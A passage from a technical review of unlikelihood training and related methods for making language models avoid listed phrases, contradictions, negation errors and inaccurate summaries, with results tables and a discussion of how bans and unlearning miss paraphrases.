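where m is a margin. Once an alternative leads the rejected token by m, it no longer contributes. With m = 2, training stops promoting "Nadia" when it is about seven times as probable as "Elara". Two further terms hold the logits near their original values, loosely for the tokens in the comparison and tightly for the rest of the vocabulary.

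The paper compares FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that widens the gap between a preferred and a rejected output relative to the original model. Both methods used the same training pairs, and GPT-5 scored the resulting stories.

| Training of Gemma-3-12B | Patterns on the list | Reduction in listed patterns | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
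| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO removed more of the listed phrases than DPO and preserved writing quality, while DPO lowered quality more as the list grew. When a second AI judge scored stories of about 30,000 tokens, DPO with the longest list reduced the score from 51.3 to 26.9, whereas the score with FTPO was 52.3. Results on other models varied. With a list of 1,000 patterns, FTPO reduced their use by 89% on Mistral-Small but only 66% on Llama-3.3-70B, where the researchers had to restrict training to the output layer to prevent repetitive and broken text. No human readers took part, and the paper calls for a replication with people.

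One run gives the best evidence for measuring quality alongside suppression. The researchers set the margin so high that it effectively disappeared, and listed phrases fell by 98%, more than in any other run. But the model was repeating single words, and its writing quality fell to 20, compared with 68 for the untrained model. By the count that Zhang and colleagues used for block loss, this would have been the most successful model in the paper. Constraining the compared logits more tightly left quality at 70 but reduced listed phrases by only 56%.

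Unlikelihood training was not among the methods compared, so it is unclear whether it would behave more like FTPO or DPO. Like FTPO, it pushes less against a rejected token as that token becomes rare, but its loss has no term to hold the other logits in place. On generated text, it also favours the single most likely alternative. If a model overuses "Elara" in stories, that alternative may be another overused name.

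*Antislop* also includes a sampler that blocks phrases during generation. Once a listed phrase has been generated, the sampler goes back to the start of the phrase, lowers the probability of its first token and samples again. This removed every listed phrase and slightly improved the writing, but it slowed generation by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list. Training the model avoids this slowdown.

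The sampler has an advantage in cases like the outline on abortion, because its operator can set a milder ban that still allows a listed word when it has no good substitute. In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and "tapestry" is on the list. The ban lowers the word's probability from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the next candidate, "mural", has only 0.0005, so the model still writes "tapestry". An unlikelihood penalty, by contrast, pushes hardest against a word when the model is nearly certain of it, even if the word has no substitute.

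### Which part of a phrase to penalise

Many words and nearly all phrases consist of several tokens. If a tokeniser splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token everywhere also removes "cat" and any other word that begins with that token. *Antislop* tested such bans and found that applying them to 8,000 patterns reduced writing quality to 28.

FTPO also acts on the first token, but only in contexts where the listed phrase followed. A training example might end at "She sat motionless, almost", with "cat" as the rejected token, while "The cat slept" would not be in the training set. The penalty can still affect other words in the same context. "Cataleptic" would also become less likely there if it began with the same token.

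Block loss penalises every token in the phrase, which divides the penalty unhelpfully between them. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.10 after "almost", and "atonic" a probability of 0.90 after "cat", so "catatonic" has a probability of 0.09. The table shows how strongly four losses push down the logit of each token.

| Loss | Push on "cat" | Push on "atonic" |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood on the first token | 0.10 | 0 |
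| Unlikelihood on every token | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Minimising log p of the whole word | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Unlikelihood on the whole word | 0.089 | 0.010 |

If each token of "catatonic" is penalized separately, 90% of the pressure falls on "atonic", because the rest of a word is nearly certain once the model has begun it. The model could therefore learn to keep writing "cat" but finish with something else, which might not be a word. This may be part of the reason Devaraj and colleagues, who penalized individual tokens, got misspelled disease names. In a stock phrase such as "voice barely above a whisper", the same imbalance would encourage the model to keep the opening and change only the ending.

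The third row is He and Glass's loss without their exemption for common words. It pushes hardest on the least likely token, which here is the word's first token, but it needs a stopping rule like theirs.

The last row treats the whole word as a single unwanted event. If P is the product of the token probabilities, the loss is −log(1 − P), and the push on a token with probability p is

(1 − p) · P/(1 − P)

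This is He and Glass's push multiplied by the odds of the whole word. It also falls mainly on "cat", but it gets weaker as the word becomes less likely. None of the experiments described here used it, and it would have almost no effect on sentences as improbable as the insults on He and Glass's list.

Penalising the start of a phrase can also suppress harmless text when that start is a common word. "I hate you" begins with "I", which opens countless harmless replies, so He and Glass exempted that word. "Voice" is also harmless in most sentences, so for the stock phrase that begins "voice barely", a developer might do better to penalise "barely", the first token that distinguishes the phrase. FTPO penalises the first token regardless. The trained model's overall variety of vocabulary stayed within 5% of the original model's, but that average could hide the loss of a few useful words.

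## Contradicting sentences as the set to avoid

A sentence made of ordinary words can contradict something said earlier, and no list of banned words would catch it. Li and colleagues therefore trained dialogue models on pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second contradicts the first. Other researchers have since penalised false statements about a character, wrong answers to negated questions and inaccurate summaries.

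### How Dialogue NLI identifies contradictions

The pairs came from Dialogue NLI, a dataset that Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (a neutral pair). Dialogue NLI's sentences come from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers play characters described by a few facts, such as "I have a pet dog".

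Crowdworkers summarised each of 10,832 such facts as a triple, for example (I, have_pet, dog). Software then linked lines of dialogue to the triples by matching words. Two sentences with the same triple count as entailing, and three rules produce contradictions:

- Changing the relation pairs a sentence about liking to cook with one about not enjoying it.
- Changing the entity pairs "I'm a lawyer" with "I'm a doctor", or a short person with a tall one.
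- Changing a number turns three sisters into four.

Changes of entity account for 71% of the roughly 110,000 contradictions in the training set. Some are not strict contradictions, since a person could be both a lawyer and a doctor. Welleck and colleagues count two statements as contradictory if the same character would be unlikely to make both.

Three people also checked each pair in the test set, and at least two agreed with the label for only 71% of the 5,700 contradictions. The training pairs came from the same rules without this check, so a sizeable minority of the sentences that Li and colleagues penalised may have been acceptable.

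### Harmless words in a bad sentence

Li and colleagues treat the first sentence of each pair as the context and the second as its continuation. If the pair is entailing or neutral, the model learns the continuation by likelihood training. If the pair is contradicting, the unlikelihood loss penalises every token of the continuation.

Suppose the context ends with "I do not like running though" and the contradicting continuation is "I love running." Most of the continuation's tokens are harmless even in this context, because "I" could begin "I despise running" and "I love" could begin "I love swimming". The contradiction appears only when "running" follows "I love".

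The penalty pushes each token's logit down by the token's probability, so it affects mainly predictable tokens. The probabilities below are invented, but they give the sentence a perplexity of about 25, close to the 25.5 that Li and colleagues measured before applying the penalty.

| Token | Probability and downward push | Share of the total push |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.200 | 39% |
| love | 0.004 | 1% |
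| running | 0.010 | 2% |
| full stop | 0.300 | 58% |

Good examples can repair much of the damage. If the training data also contained "I despise running" as a continuation of this context, the likelihood term would push "I" up by 0.8, four times as hard as the penalty pushes it down. Good examples protect the full stop less, because no consistent reply has "I love running" before it.

Contradictions made by changing a number have an even larger share of harmless words. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the context includes a sentence about working in real estate for 12 years, and the contradiction repeats it almost exactly but changes the number to "fifteen", so only one of its 17 words is wrong. Before the penalty was applied, the contradiction had a perplexity of 3.1, so the model gave most of the copied words high probability and the penalty on them was strong. A model could learn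 to avoid close copies of the context, whether or not they contradict it.

The problem is worse when bad examples outnumber good ones. *Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the unlikelihood loss to failed attempts at reasoning problems. There were between 5 and 400 failed attempts for each correct one. Correct and failed attempts often begin with the same steps, and the paper warns that training on both creates a conflict when α is large. If a correct first step also begins five failed attempts, and every attempt counts equally, the loss on a token in that step is lowest when the token's probability is 1/(1 + 5α), or about 0.17 when α = 1.

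### Results on contradictions not used in training

Li and colleagues first tested pairs of single sentences. They compared a dialogue model trained only with likelihood with one that also learned from Dialogue NLI. In the table, "triple-entailing" sentences express the same fact as the context but come from a different conversation. The last two columns show how often the model gave an acceptable sentence a lower perplexity than a contradicting one.

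| Continuation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Chosen over a contradiction, before | Chosen over a contradiction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailing | 8.5 | 9.1 | 72% | 96% |
| Triple-entailing | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41% | 85% |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18% | 78% |
| Contradicting | 12.5 | 248.9 | – | – |

The original model chose the neutral sentence over the contradiction only 18% of the time, far worse than guessing. Li and colleagues attribute this to contradictions sharing many words with the context, which makes them easy to predict. After training, the average token in a contradiction was about 20 times less probable, and the model chose the neutral sentence 78% of the time.

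Acceptable sentences also became somewhat less probable. The perplexity of triple-entailing sentences rose by 52%, even though the model was also trained directly to make such sentences more likely. This is probably because they share so many words with contradictions about the same facts. On ordinary conversations from ConvAI2, perplexity rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

The second test placed the sentences in full conversations, where the contradicted statement could be anywhere in the character description or the earlier dialogue. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, a much smaller change than in the first test. The model chose the neutral sentence over the contradiction in 69.8% of cases, up from 36.8%. Unlike in the first test, acceptable sentences did not become less likely. Their perplexity fell from 23.3 to 21.5 for triple-entailing sentences and from 45.1 to 40.3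 for neutral ones.

### How general the learning was

The test pairs were not in the training data, so the model learned more than a list of forbidden sentences. Li and colleagues' printed examples also suggest that it learned to use the context. Both contexts below begin with a remark about enjoying baseball and basketball.

| End of the context | Continuation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
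|---|---|---|---|
| I do not like running though. | I love running. | 25.5 | 226.9 |
| I do not like running though. | I despise running. | 29.9 | 9.4 |
| I do like running though. | I love running. | 26.2 | 3.1 |
| I do like running though. | I despise running. | 42.8 | 247.1 |

The same sentence became much more or much less probable depending on what came before it. A model that had only learned to avoid the word "love" could not produce this pattern.

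However, the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs and used the same relations and the same three rules for making contradictions. Some of the success could come from regularities in the sentences these rules produce. Welleck and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and it got 57% of the test labels right, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label. When they trained a similar classifier on SNLI, a dataset of pairs based on image captions, it got only 46% right on Dialogue NLI, even though it saw both sentences. At least for the classifiers of 2018, learning to recognise contradictions in one dataset did not prepare them well for another.

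Li and colleagues also did not test a model trained only on the acceptable pairs, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of extra likelihood training on dialogue pairs.

The more serious limitation is that the experiments measured perplexity and choices between two sentences, but didn't count contradictions in replies the model wrote freely. When a model writes freely, it chooses among all possible replies, so it could do well on both measures and still contradict itself in a conversation.

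Welleck and colleagues' earlier method, which was tested in conversation, left the dialogue model unchanged and used a classifier to mark down candidate replies that contradicted the character description. On test sets built from the triples, the share of contradictory top choices fell from 32.5% to 9.0% for statements about possessions, from 17.6% to 4.1% for likes, and from 8.0% to 5.7% for personal attributes. In live conversations, the share of replies that people judged contradictory fell from about 25% to 16%, with considerable uncertainty in both figures. That proportional reduction is about half as large as those for possessions and likes. Li and colleagues' figures could likewise overstate the benefit in conversation.

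### Keeping to a character description

In *BoB*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a dialogue model could learn about contradictions from non-dialogue text. One component of their model drafts a reply, and another revises it using the character description. They trained the second component on about 130,000 entailing and 130,000 contradicting pairs from MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs. As in Li and colleagues' method, the loss penalised every token of a contradicting sentence. The penalty had nine times the weight of the likelihood term on entailing sentences.

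They then measured perplexity on pairs from Dialogue NLI. Contradicting replies had a perplexity of 83.4 and entailing replies 7.3, a gap of 76.1. Without unlikelihood training, the gap was 7.8. This is better evidence of generalisation than Li and colleagues' test, because here the training and test contradictions came from different datasets.

Song and colleagues also had people rate 100 generated replies from each model. A reply scored 1 if it was consistent with the description, 0 if it was irrelevant to it, and −1 if it contradicted it. The average was 0.60 with unlikelihood training and 0.48 without it. On Chinese social media conversations chosen to involve personal facts, the averages were 0.15 and 0.09. The perplexity gap grew about tenfold in the first experiment and twentyfold in the second, but the replies became only modestly more consistent.

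Even this modest improvement may not come entirely from the penalty. Fluency ratings also rose, from 3.81 to 4.12 out of 5, and Song and colleagues credit the model's fluency to the extra MNLI text, which the version without unlikelihood training may not have used. Later methods use inference data in other ways. *MoCoRP* (2025) lists BoB alongside one system that stores what it learns from such data in separate memories and another that uses a classifier to select relevant facts about the character.

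### Penalising one word in a negated sentence

The penalty can apply to a single word instead of the whole sentence if a rule can identify the word that makes the sentence false. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) used this approach on BERT, a model that fills gaps in sentences. BERT often completed both "The capital of Cuba is" and "The capital of Cuba is not" with "Havana".

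Rules based on grammatical analysis negate sentences from Wikipedia, turning "Humans have a rational soul" into "Humans do not have a rational soul". The model reads the original sentence followed by the negated one with "soul" missing, and the loss penalises only the prediction of "soul". A reviewer judged 94 of 100 such negations correct. To preserve the model's other knowledge, a second loss keeps its predictions on unaltered sentences close to those of the original BERT.

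The researchers then tested the model on negated statements from LAMA, a set of factual sentences with gaps. The error rate is how often the model's top choice was the answer to the original, positive statement. The figures below are averages over LAMA's four sources of facts.

| Model | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| BERT, unchanged | 9.0% |
| Trained only to preserve its predictions | 8.0% |
| Penalty without the original sentence as context | 8.1% |
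| Penalty with the original sentence as context | 3.9% |

Accuracy on the positive statements hardly changed. The penalty worked well only when training included the sentence that made the answer wrong. At test time, the model applied what it had learned to statements that had no such sentence beside them.

The method did not work on a larger BERT model, whose average error rate rose from 9.2% to 9.5%. With a learning rate ten times as high, the error rate fell to 7.7%, but accuracy on positive statements also fell, from 19.4% to 15.7%. Hosseini and colleagues used smaller batches for this model and say that it needs further tuning, so its size may not be why the method failed.

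Language models still make errors with negation in 2026. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer under negation in 52% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40%. The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Inside four of these models, the researchers found that negation suppresses the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris" for a question about capitals. The suppression can be too weak, or it can fail when the favoured alternative is itself the original answer.

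Yoon and colleagues propose a loss that applies a larger correction when the model was more confident in its original answer. They report fewer negation failures and less damage to general abilities than with their baselines, which included unlikelihood training.

### Unlikelihood and contrastive training on the same bad summaries

A summary can contradict its source by changing a name or adding an invented detail. In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) compared two ways of training a model on the same inaccurate summaries. Unlikelihood training penalised every token in them, with the same weight as the likelihood term. Contrastive training penalised no individual tokens, but drew the model's internal representations of whole accurate summaries together and moved them away from those of inaccurate ones.

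They made inaccurate summaries in several ways. For some, software took a human-written summary and swapped one name for another from the article. For others, BART replaced names with invented ones, or a summariser rewrote everything from a certain point onwards. The rest were the summariser's own outputs in which it had given a name or number low probability.

The table shows results for BART on XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries. QuestEval estimates factual accuracy by comparing answers drawn from the article and the summary. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the human-written summary. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

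| Inaccurate summaries used | QuestEval, unlikelihood | QuestEval, contrastive | ROUGE-L, unlikelihood | ROUGE-L, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names swapped | 32.90 | 33.30 | 34.96 | 35.60 |
| Names replaced by BART | 33.21 | 33.32 | 33.89 | 36.02 |
| Rewritten around a changed relation | 30.86 | 33.22 | 37.18 | 36.21 |
| The model's own uncertain summaries | 32.01 | 33.35 | 32.04 | 36.19 |

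With likelihood training alone, the model scored 33.09 on QuestEval and 37.14 on ROUGE-L. Contrastive training improved the factual score in all four cases, while unlikelihood training lowered it in three.

Contrastive training had a higher QuestEval score than unlikelihood training in 23 of 28 comparisons, which covered two models, two datasets and seven kinds of inaccurate summary. Most of the differences were small, and QuestEval correlates only moderately with the errors people find, so the individual wins mean little. More importantly, unlikelihood training sometimes did substantial harm. Penalising the model's own uncertain summaries lowered ROUGE-L on XSum by about five points for both BART and PEGASUS, the other model tested, while contrastive training on the same summaries lowered it by about one point. The penalty on harmless words is a likely cause, because a model's own summary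 consists mostly of words to which it assigns high probability, and many of them are correct.

People also compared summaries from both methods with those of the likelihood-trained BART model. On XSum, they judged the contrastive summaries more accurate in 31% of cases and less accurate in 7%. For unlikelihood training, the figures were 26% and 12%. The contrastive and unlikelihood models were trained on different inaccurate summaries, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. The contrastive model more often replaced an error with the correct fact, and a penalty on the wrong words does not supply that fact.

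*The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) also uses a contrastive method, but on individual tokens. It adapts Jiang and colleagues' loss to cases where no correct token is given. For each token of a bad reply, it draws an alternative from the model's most probable tokens and uses that as the correct one.

Adolphs and colleagues tested the CRINGE loss on avoiding contradictions, safe replies and open-ended conversation, with unlikelihood training among the baselines. For contradictions, a classifier judged the models' freely generated replies, as in the earlier *DIRECTOR* (2022). Their best version, which had the best overall results on the three tasks, also trains on the model's own replies after a classifier has labelled them. Its comparison with unlikelihood training on a fixed set is therefore unequal, because it has these additional examples.

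The CRINGE loss changes which tokens gain probability, but it still penalises every token in the bad reply. If the bad reply is "I love running", the loss might lower the probability of "I" and raise that of "Yes", even though "I despise running" would have been a consistent answer.

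## Why a list misses other wordings of the same thing

A model trained not to write "I love running" might write "Running is my favourite hobby" instead. The list contains specific strings of tokens, but the developer usually objects to something that many strings could express. Whether this matters depends on what the model writes instead and why the developer banned the original wording.

### Four kinds of escape

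Suppose a style guide bans "utilise", and the model would otherwise write "Visitors may utilise the side entrance." The table compares this ban with a ban on an insult.

| Kind of escape | Ban on "utilise" | Ban on "idiot" |
|---|---|---|
| Different tokens or capitals | "Utilise", "UTILISE" | "IDIOT" |
| Spelling or inflection | "utilize", "utilising" | "idiots", "idiotic" |
| Synonym | "use" | "fool" |
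| Rephrased sentence | "The side entrance is open to visitors" | "You couldn't find your own feet" |

Different tokens can produce the same visible word. Many tokenisers have one token for a word after a space and others for the same word after a bracket or quotation mark, or with a capital letter. A list that contains only one of these tokens misses the others.

English spelling and inflection add few alternatives. "Utilise" has four verb forms, each of which can also be spelled with a "z", so eight strings cover the verb. A thesaurus might add a dozen synonyms.

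A sentence can be reworded in many ways. "Visitors may utilise the side entrance after six" has five parts: who, the permission, the verb, the entrance and the time. If each part has four possible wordings, such as "visitors", "guests", "callers" and "members of the public" for the first, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sentences. A list of 100 sentences would cover less than a tenth of them. Banning the word "utilise" would cover only the 256 that contain it.

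Real sentences can have many more wordings. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) used a collection of about 15 million Czech translations of 50 English sentences, an average of 300,000 each.

### Where the lost probability goes

The unlikelihood loss directly penalises only the listed tokens. On generated text, its gradient shifts most of the probability they lose to the most probable alternatives. These are often near-synonyms, because likelihood training has already favoured words that suit the context, so the model can use them without having to learn a new wording.

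It is harder to predict where the probability ends up after thousands of updates. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also describes a single negative update as shifting a model towards an implicit target, but adds that ordinary training may change this over time. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a harmful case called the squeezing effect. In training that compares preferred and rejected answers, pushing down an answer that is already very unlikely can also lower the probability of the preferred answer. The unlikelihood loss should be less prone to this because it pushes a token down less as the token becomes less likely.

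A synonym is acceptable if the developer objected only to the word. Devaraj and colleagues, for example, penalised technical vocabulary because they wanted plainer words with the same meaning. But a synonym does not help if the developer objected to the meaning. "Fool" is as insulting as "idiot", and a model that must not call Sydney the capital of Australia should not call it "Australia's seat of government" either. A developer who bans a competitor's trademark would accept a description of the product, but not the name in capitals.

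Developers should measure success in a way that reflects this difference. Zhang and colleagues criticised filters because they can miss words that are not exact matches, but their own test of block loss had the same gap. A model that replaced a listed insult with an unlisted one would have improved its score.

### Forbidden words that return in another form

Jon and colleagues measured how often a translation system avoids one form of a forbidden word but produces another. They trained a model on 61 million pairs of English and Czech sentences and compared three ways to ban words, none of which used the unlikelihood loss:

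- **Learned constraints** teach the model to obey a list attached to the English sentence. To make training examples, the researchers translated the training sentences with an earlier model and listed the words in its output that were missing from the human translation. The correct answer therefore never contained a listed word.
- **A score penalty** subtracts a fixed amount from a token's score during generation if that token would complete a forbidden word.
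- **Beam filtering** discards partial translations that contain a forbidden word. Milder settings discard them only when the model gave the word a low probability.

In one test of learned constraints, researchers had a model translate news articles and compared the output with human translations. They banned every word that did not appear in the human version and had the model translate again. They counted exact matches first, then matches by lemma, the dictionary form that "utilised" and "utilising" share.

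| List given to the model | Banned words that returned exactly | Banned words that returned in any form | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 30.9 |
| Full words | 9% | 34% | 38.5 |
| Stems | 22% | 39% | 36.9 |

By exact matching, the model with the full-word list avoided 91% of the banned words. But it used another 25% in a different form, so more than a quarter of the apparent successes were false. The true share may be slightly higher because the software sometimes assigned different lemmas to the same word, which is probably why the first row shows 96% instead of 100%.

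In one sentence with eight banned words, the model still used four with different endings and a fifth with a different spelling, "diskuzi" for "diskusi". In another translation, it put an opening quotation mark directly before a banned word, so the tokeniser split the word differently and the ban on its usual tokens no longer applied. Sometimes the ban worked as intended, as when the model replaced the Czech loanword "bodyguard" with a phrase meaning "personal guard".

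The researchers chose the words for the full-word list by comparing the first attempt with the human translation that BLEU also uses, so the list contained information about that translation. The higher BLEU score with this list therefore does not show that banning words improves translation. COMET, a neural measure of translation quality, fell slightly, from 0.607 to 0.597.

Jon and colleagues trained a model on lists of stems, which are words without their endings, hoping that it would avoid every form. The stem model produced more banned words by either count and had a lower BLEU score, so these figures do not support their claim that stems partly worked. They based that claim on the gap between the two counts, which narrowed from 25 percentage points to 17, but it narrowed because exact matches increased.

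Lemmas worked better when the task was to include a word, which takes only one correct form, whereas a ban has to cover them all. In *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages*, Jon, Aires and colleagues (2021) gave a model the lemmas of required words and let it choose the endings. This removed grammatical agreement errors, which had made up 46% of an earlier system's errors.

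Blocking a token sequence doesn't guarantee that the word never appears. At its strictest setting, beam filtering still let through 3% to 9% of the forbidden words, depending on the task and the version of the filter. It probably missed words that were capitalized or split into tokens differently, because the filter checked tokens while the researchers counted words regardless of capitals.

The 25% figure is good evidence that exact matching can badly overstate success, but it doesn't show how often an unlikelihood-trained model would evade a ban. Czech has many more word endings than English, so an English model would probably evade bans less often by changing a word's ending. A model that reads a list of bans also works differently from one trained with a penalty.

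### Tests with paraphrases

A direct test would be to penalise one wording with the unlikelihood loss and then measure how often the model produces paraphrases of it. None of the unlikelihood experiments described here did this, and such tests are hard to find elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model forget particular content.

In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) used 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two compliant answers that had the same meaning but different wording. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on all three kinds of answer in stages, using six different orders. Then they penalised one of the compliant answers by gradient ascent, which minimises log p, and tracked the probability of all three.

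After ten passes, the other wording had survived in four of the six models. In the remaining two, both compliant answers had become less probable than the refusal. The models differed only in the order of their earlier training, so a developer who did not know that order could not have predicted whether the suppression would spread. The experiment used one small model and 40 prompts. Suppression might also spread less with the unlikelihood loss, because its push weakens as the penalised answer becomes rare.

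A paraphrase can also become less likely because training has damaged the whole model. In a larger experiment, Yu and colleagues penalised "Sorry, I can not assist you" and measured the average fall in log probability across that phrase and 20 rewordings. The largest average fall was 14.9, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The same training changed the average log probability of correct answers about unrelated fictional authors by about 2.5, which is a factor of 12 in probability. We can't tell from an average over all 21 phrases whether the suppression spread to the rewordings because of their meaning, especially when unrelated answers change this much.

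Most unlearning studies reword the question and keep the answer the same. Their results are relevant to fixed sets that store each bad continuation with its context, such as a question paired with a wrong answer. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to forget a fictional author's name. After unlearning, the model gave the name a probability of 0.827 when the request began "Tell me" and 0.621 when it began "What is", so neither wording shows successful forgetting.

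Changing the script made more difference. Skow and colleagues trained a model to forget the answer to a Hindi question written in Latin letters, and the answer's probability fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in the usual Hindi script, the training lowered the probability only from 0.984 to 0.955. They conclude that the methods they tested suppress particular forms of a question more than the underlying meaning.

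Indirect questions can also recover the answer. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model meant to forget that the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, a fictional author, was a civil engineer. The model did not give the answer when asked about her by name, but did when asked about a Taiwanese author known for books on leadership. Across a set of indirect questions, a fine-tuning method called RMU reduced leaks by only 6.7%, and a filter on incoming questions reduced them by 11.2%.

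Other studies have also found that testing only the original wording can be misleading. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that an established benchmark greatly overestimated forgetting, partly because it lacked paraphrased questions. *OFMU* (2025) tested several methods on paraphrases, multi-step reasoning questions, and questions in another language. Two of the more balanced methods got worse on the last two, which suggests that simple paraphrases are not the hardest test. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites further experiments in which rephrased or translated questions recovered supposedly forgotten information.

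### How far suppression spreads without a longer list

Similar wordings use many of the same parameters in a network, so suppressing one could suppress others that nobody listed. Li and colleagues' model learned to avoid contradictions that were not in its training data, and He and Glass's models became less likely to produce insults that were not on their list. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that models forgot a fact more effectively if they had learned it from several paraphrases. Perhaps learning from paraphrases links the wordings, so that penalizing one also makes the others less likely.

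A simplified calculation shows which words are most likely to be affected. Since each logit is the dot product of a context vector and a token vector, an update that changes the context vector to make a penalised word c less likely also changes the logit of another word k, in proportion to

−w_k · (w_c − w̄)

Here w_k is the vector for word k, w_c is the vector for the penalised word c, and w̄ is the average vector of every word except c, weighted by probability. The logit of word k therefore falls only if w_k has a larger dot product with w_c than with w̄.

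Suppose training penalises "utilise", and 90% of the remaining probability is on "use" and 10% on "utilize". Each word's vector has length one. The vectors for the two spellings have a dot product of 0.9 with each other, and each has a dot product of 0.6 with the vector for "use".

| Word | Dot product with "utilise" | Dot product with the average | Relative change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| utilise | 1.00 | 0.63 | −0.37 |
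| utilize | 0.90 | 0.64 | −0.26 |
| use | 0.60 | 0.96 | +0.36 |

The penalty also makes the other spelling less likely, but it makes "use" more likely, because "use" dominates the average. If the penalised word were an insult, its most probable synonym could rise in the same way while rarer variants fell. A real update also changes the network's earlier layers and the token vectors, and changing the token vectors tends to raise unlisted words in proportion to their probabilities. The calculation shows only that similarity to a penalised word does not guarantee suppression.

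Li and colleagues tested their model on held-out contradictions, but the results are limited evidence that suppression spreads to paraphrases. The held-out contradictions came from the same dataset as the training examples and were not necessarily paraphrases of penalised sentences. The experiment did not check whether penalising "I love running" also suppresses "Running is my favourite hobby". He and Glass came closer to testing this, but they used a different loss and some nearly identical insults.

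When suppression does spread, it can also reach harmless text, as it did with some of Li and colleagues' consistent statements. Skow and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models to forget facts in one language and then tested them with questions and answers in other languages. RMU achieved 63.5% of the intended reduction in those other languages. Another method, GradDiff, achieved 110.5%, which means it made the answers less likely than they were in a model that had never learned the facts.

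A negative example does not show which other outputs should also become less likely. "You are an idiot" could be an example of a forbidden word, an insult, or any remark about the user. The model also needs acceptable examples, such as "You are right" and "Dostoevsky wrote *The Idiot*", to distinguish between these possibilities.

Ordinary training text can work against the penalty if it contains the unwanted meaning in other words, because the likelihood term then makes those words more probable. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found a related problem in unlearning, where most methods failed to remove all of the target's influence when the training data contained examples similar to it.

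### Widening the list

A developer can extend the ban to more wordings, but each extension also catches some harmless text.

| Remedy | Extra wording it catches | Harmless text it may suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring capitals and token splits | "UTILISE" | "Polish", if the list contains "polish" |
| Lemmas | "utilising" | "turn left", if the list contains "leave" |
| A regular expression for words beginning "utili" | "utilisation" | "utility" |
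| Synonyms | "employ" | "The firm employs forty people" |
| Sentence embeddings | "The side entrance is open to visitors" | "The side entrance is closed to visitors" |

Ignoring capitals and token splits when matching a word usually has the fewest drawbacks. With a sequence-level penalty, software can search the finished text for the word and penalise whichever tokens produced it. Only words whose meaning depends on capitals need an exception.

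Listing lemmas catches more forms than listing exact words, but software has to use the context to tell the verb "left" from the direction. Jon and colleagues tried stems, which are cruder than lemmas. Their stem lists scored 1.6 BLEU points lower than lists of full words and did not reduce the number of banned words that returned. In unlikelihood training, a developer who lists every form should penalise the forms' total probability so that they do not interfere with each other.

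Regular expressions, which describe text patterns, can also cover constructions such as *Antislop*'s "it's not x, it's y". That pattern matches useful corrections too, like "It's not a virus, it's a bacterium". A developer can narrow the pattern to exclude them, but it will then usually miss some unwanted sentences.

Adding synonyms to the list makes sense only if the meaning is the problem. If the list enforces a plain-language guide, adding the synonyms of "utilise" would ban "use", the word the developer wanted. Synonyms of insults often have harmless meanings too. Adding "thick" because it can mean "stupid" would also discourage the model from describing fog or soup as thick.

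In another experiment, Jon and colleagues banned every word of a first translation except very common ones and scored the second attempt against up to 1,000 human translations of each sentence. The table shows the results with the score penalty, which give an idea of what happens as a model runs out of alternatives.

| Penalty | Banned words that still appeared | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 46.5 |
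| 0.2 | 89% | 46.6 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 46.0 |
| 1 | 62% | 42.6 |
| 2 | 46% | 35.5 |
| 3 | 30% | 26.8 |

The model could avoid about a quarter of the banned words with almost no loss of quality, but stronger penalties made the translations much worse. The strictest beam filter still left 9% of the banned words in the output and reduced BLEU to 8.7. Many words evidently had one good substitute, but the model could not replace nearly all of them at once and still translate well. This experiment banned far more words per sentence than most synonym lists would, so it is better evidence of how quality falls as more words are avoided than of how much quality a typical list would lose.

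Developers can also add complete rewordings to the list. He and Glass's machine-generated paraphrases reduced hits on new insults, but no list could include every wording of a sentence. The choice of examples may matter more than their number. Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in every language did more damage to other facts and to the model's ability to write in several languages. They instead chose a few languages that were likely to cover the rest well. This reduced the remaining access in other languages by 8% to 27% compared with ignoring coverage. The same approach might work for paraphrases within one language, but they did not test that.

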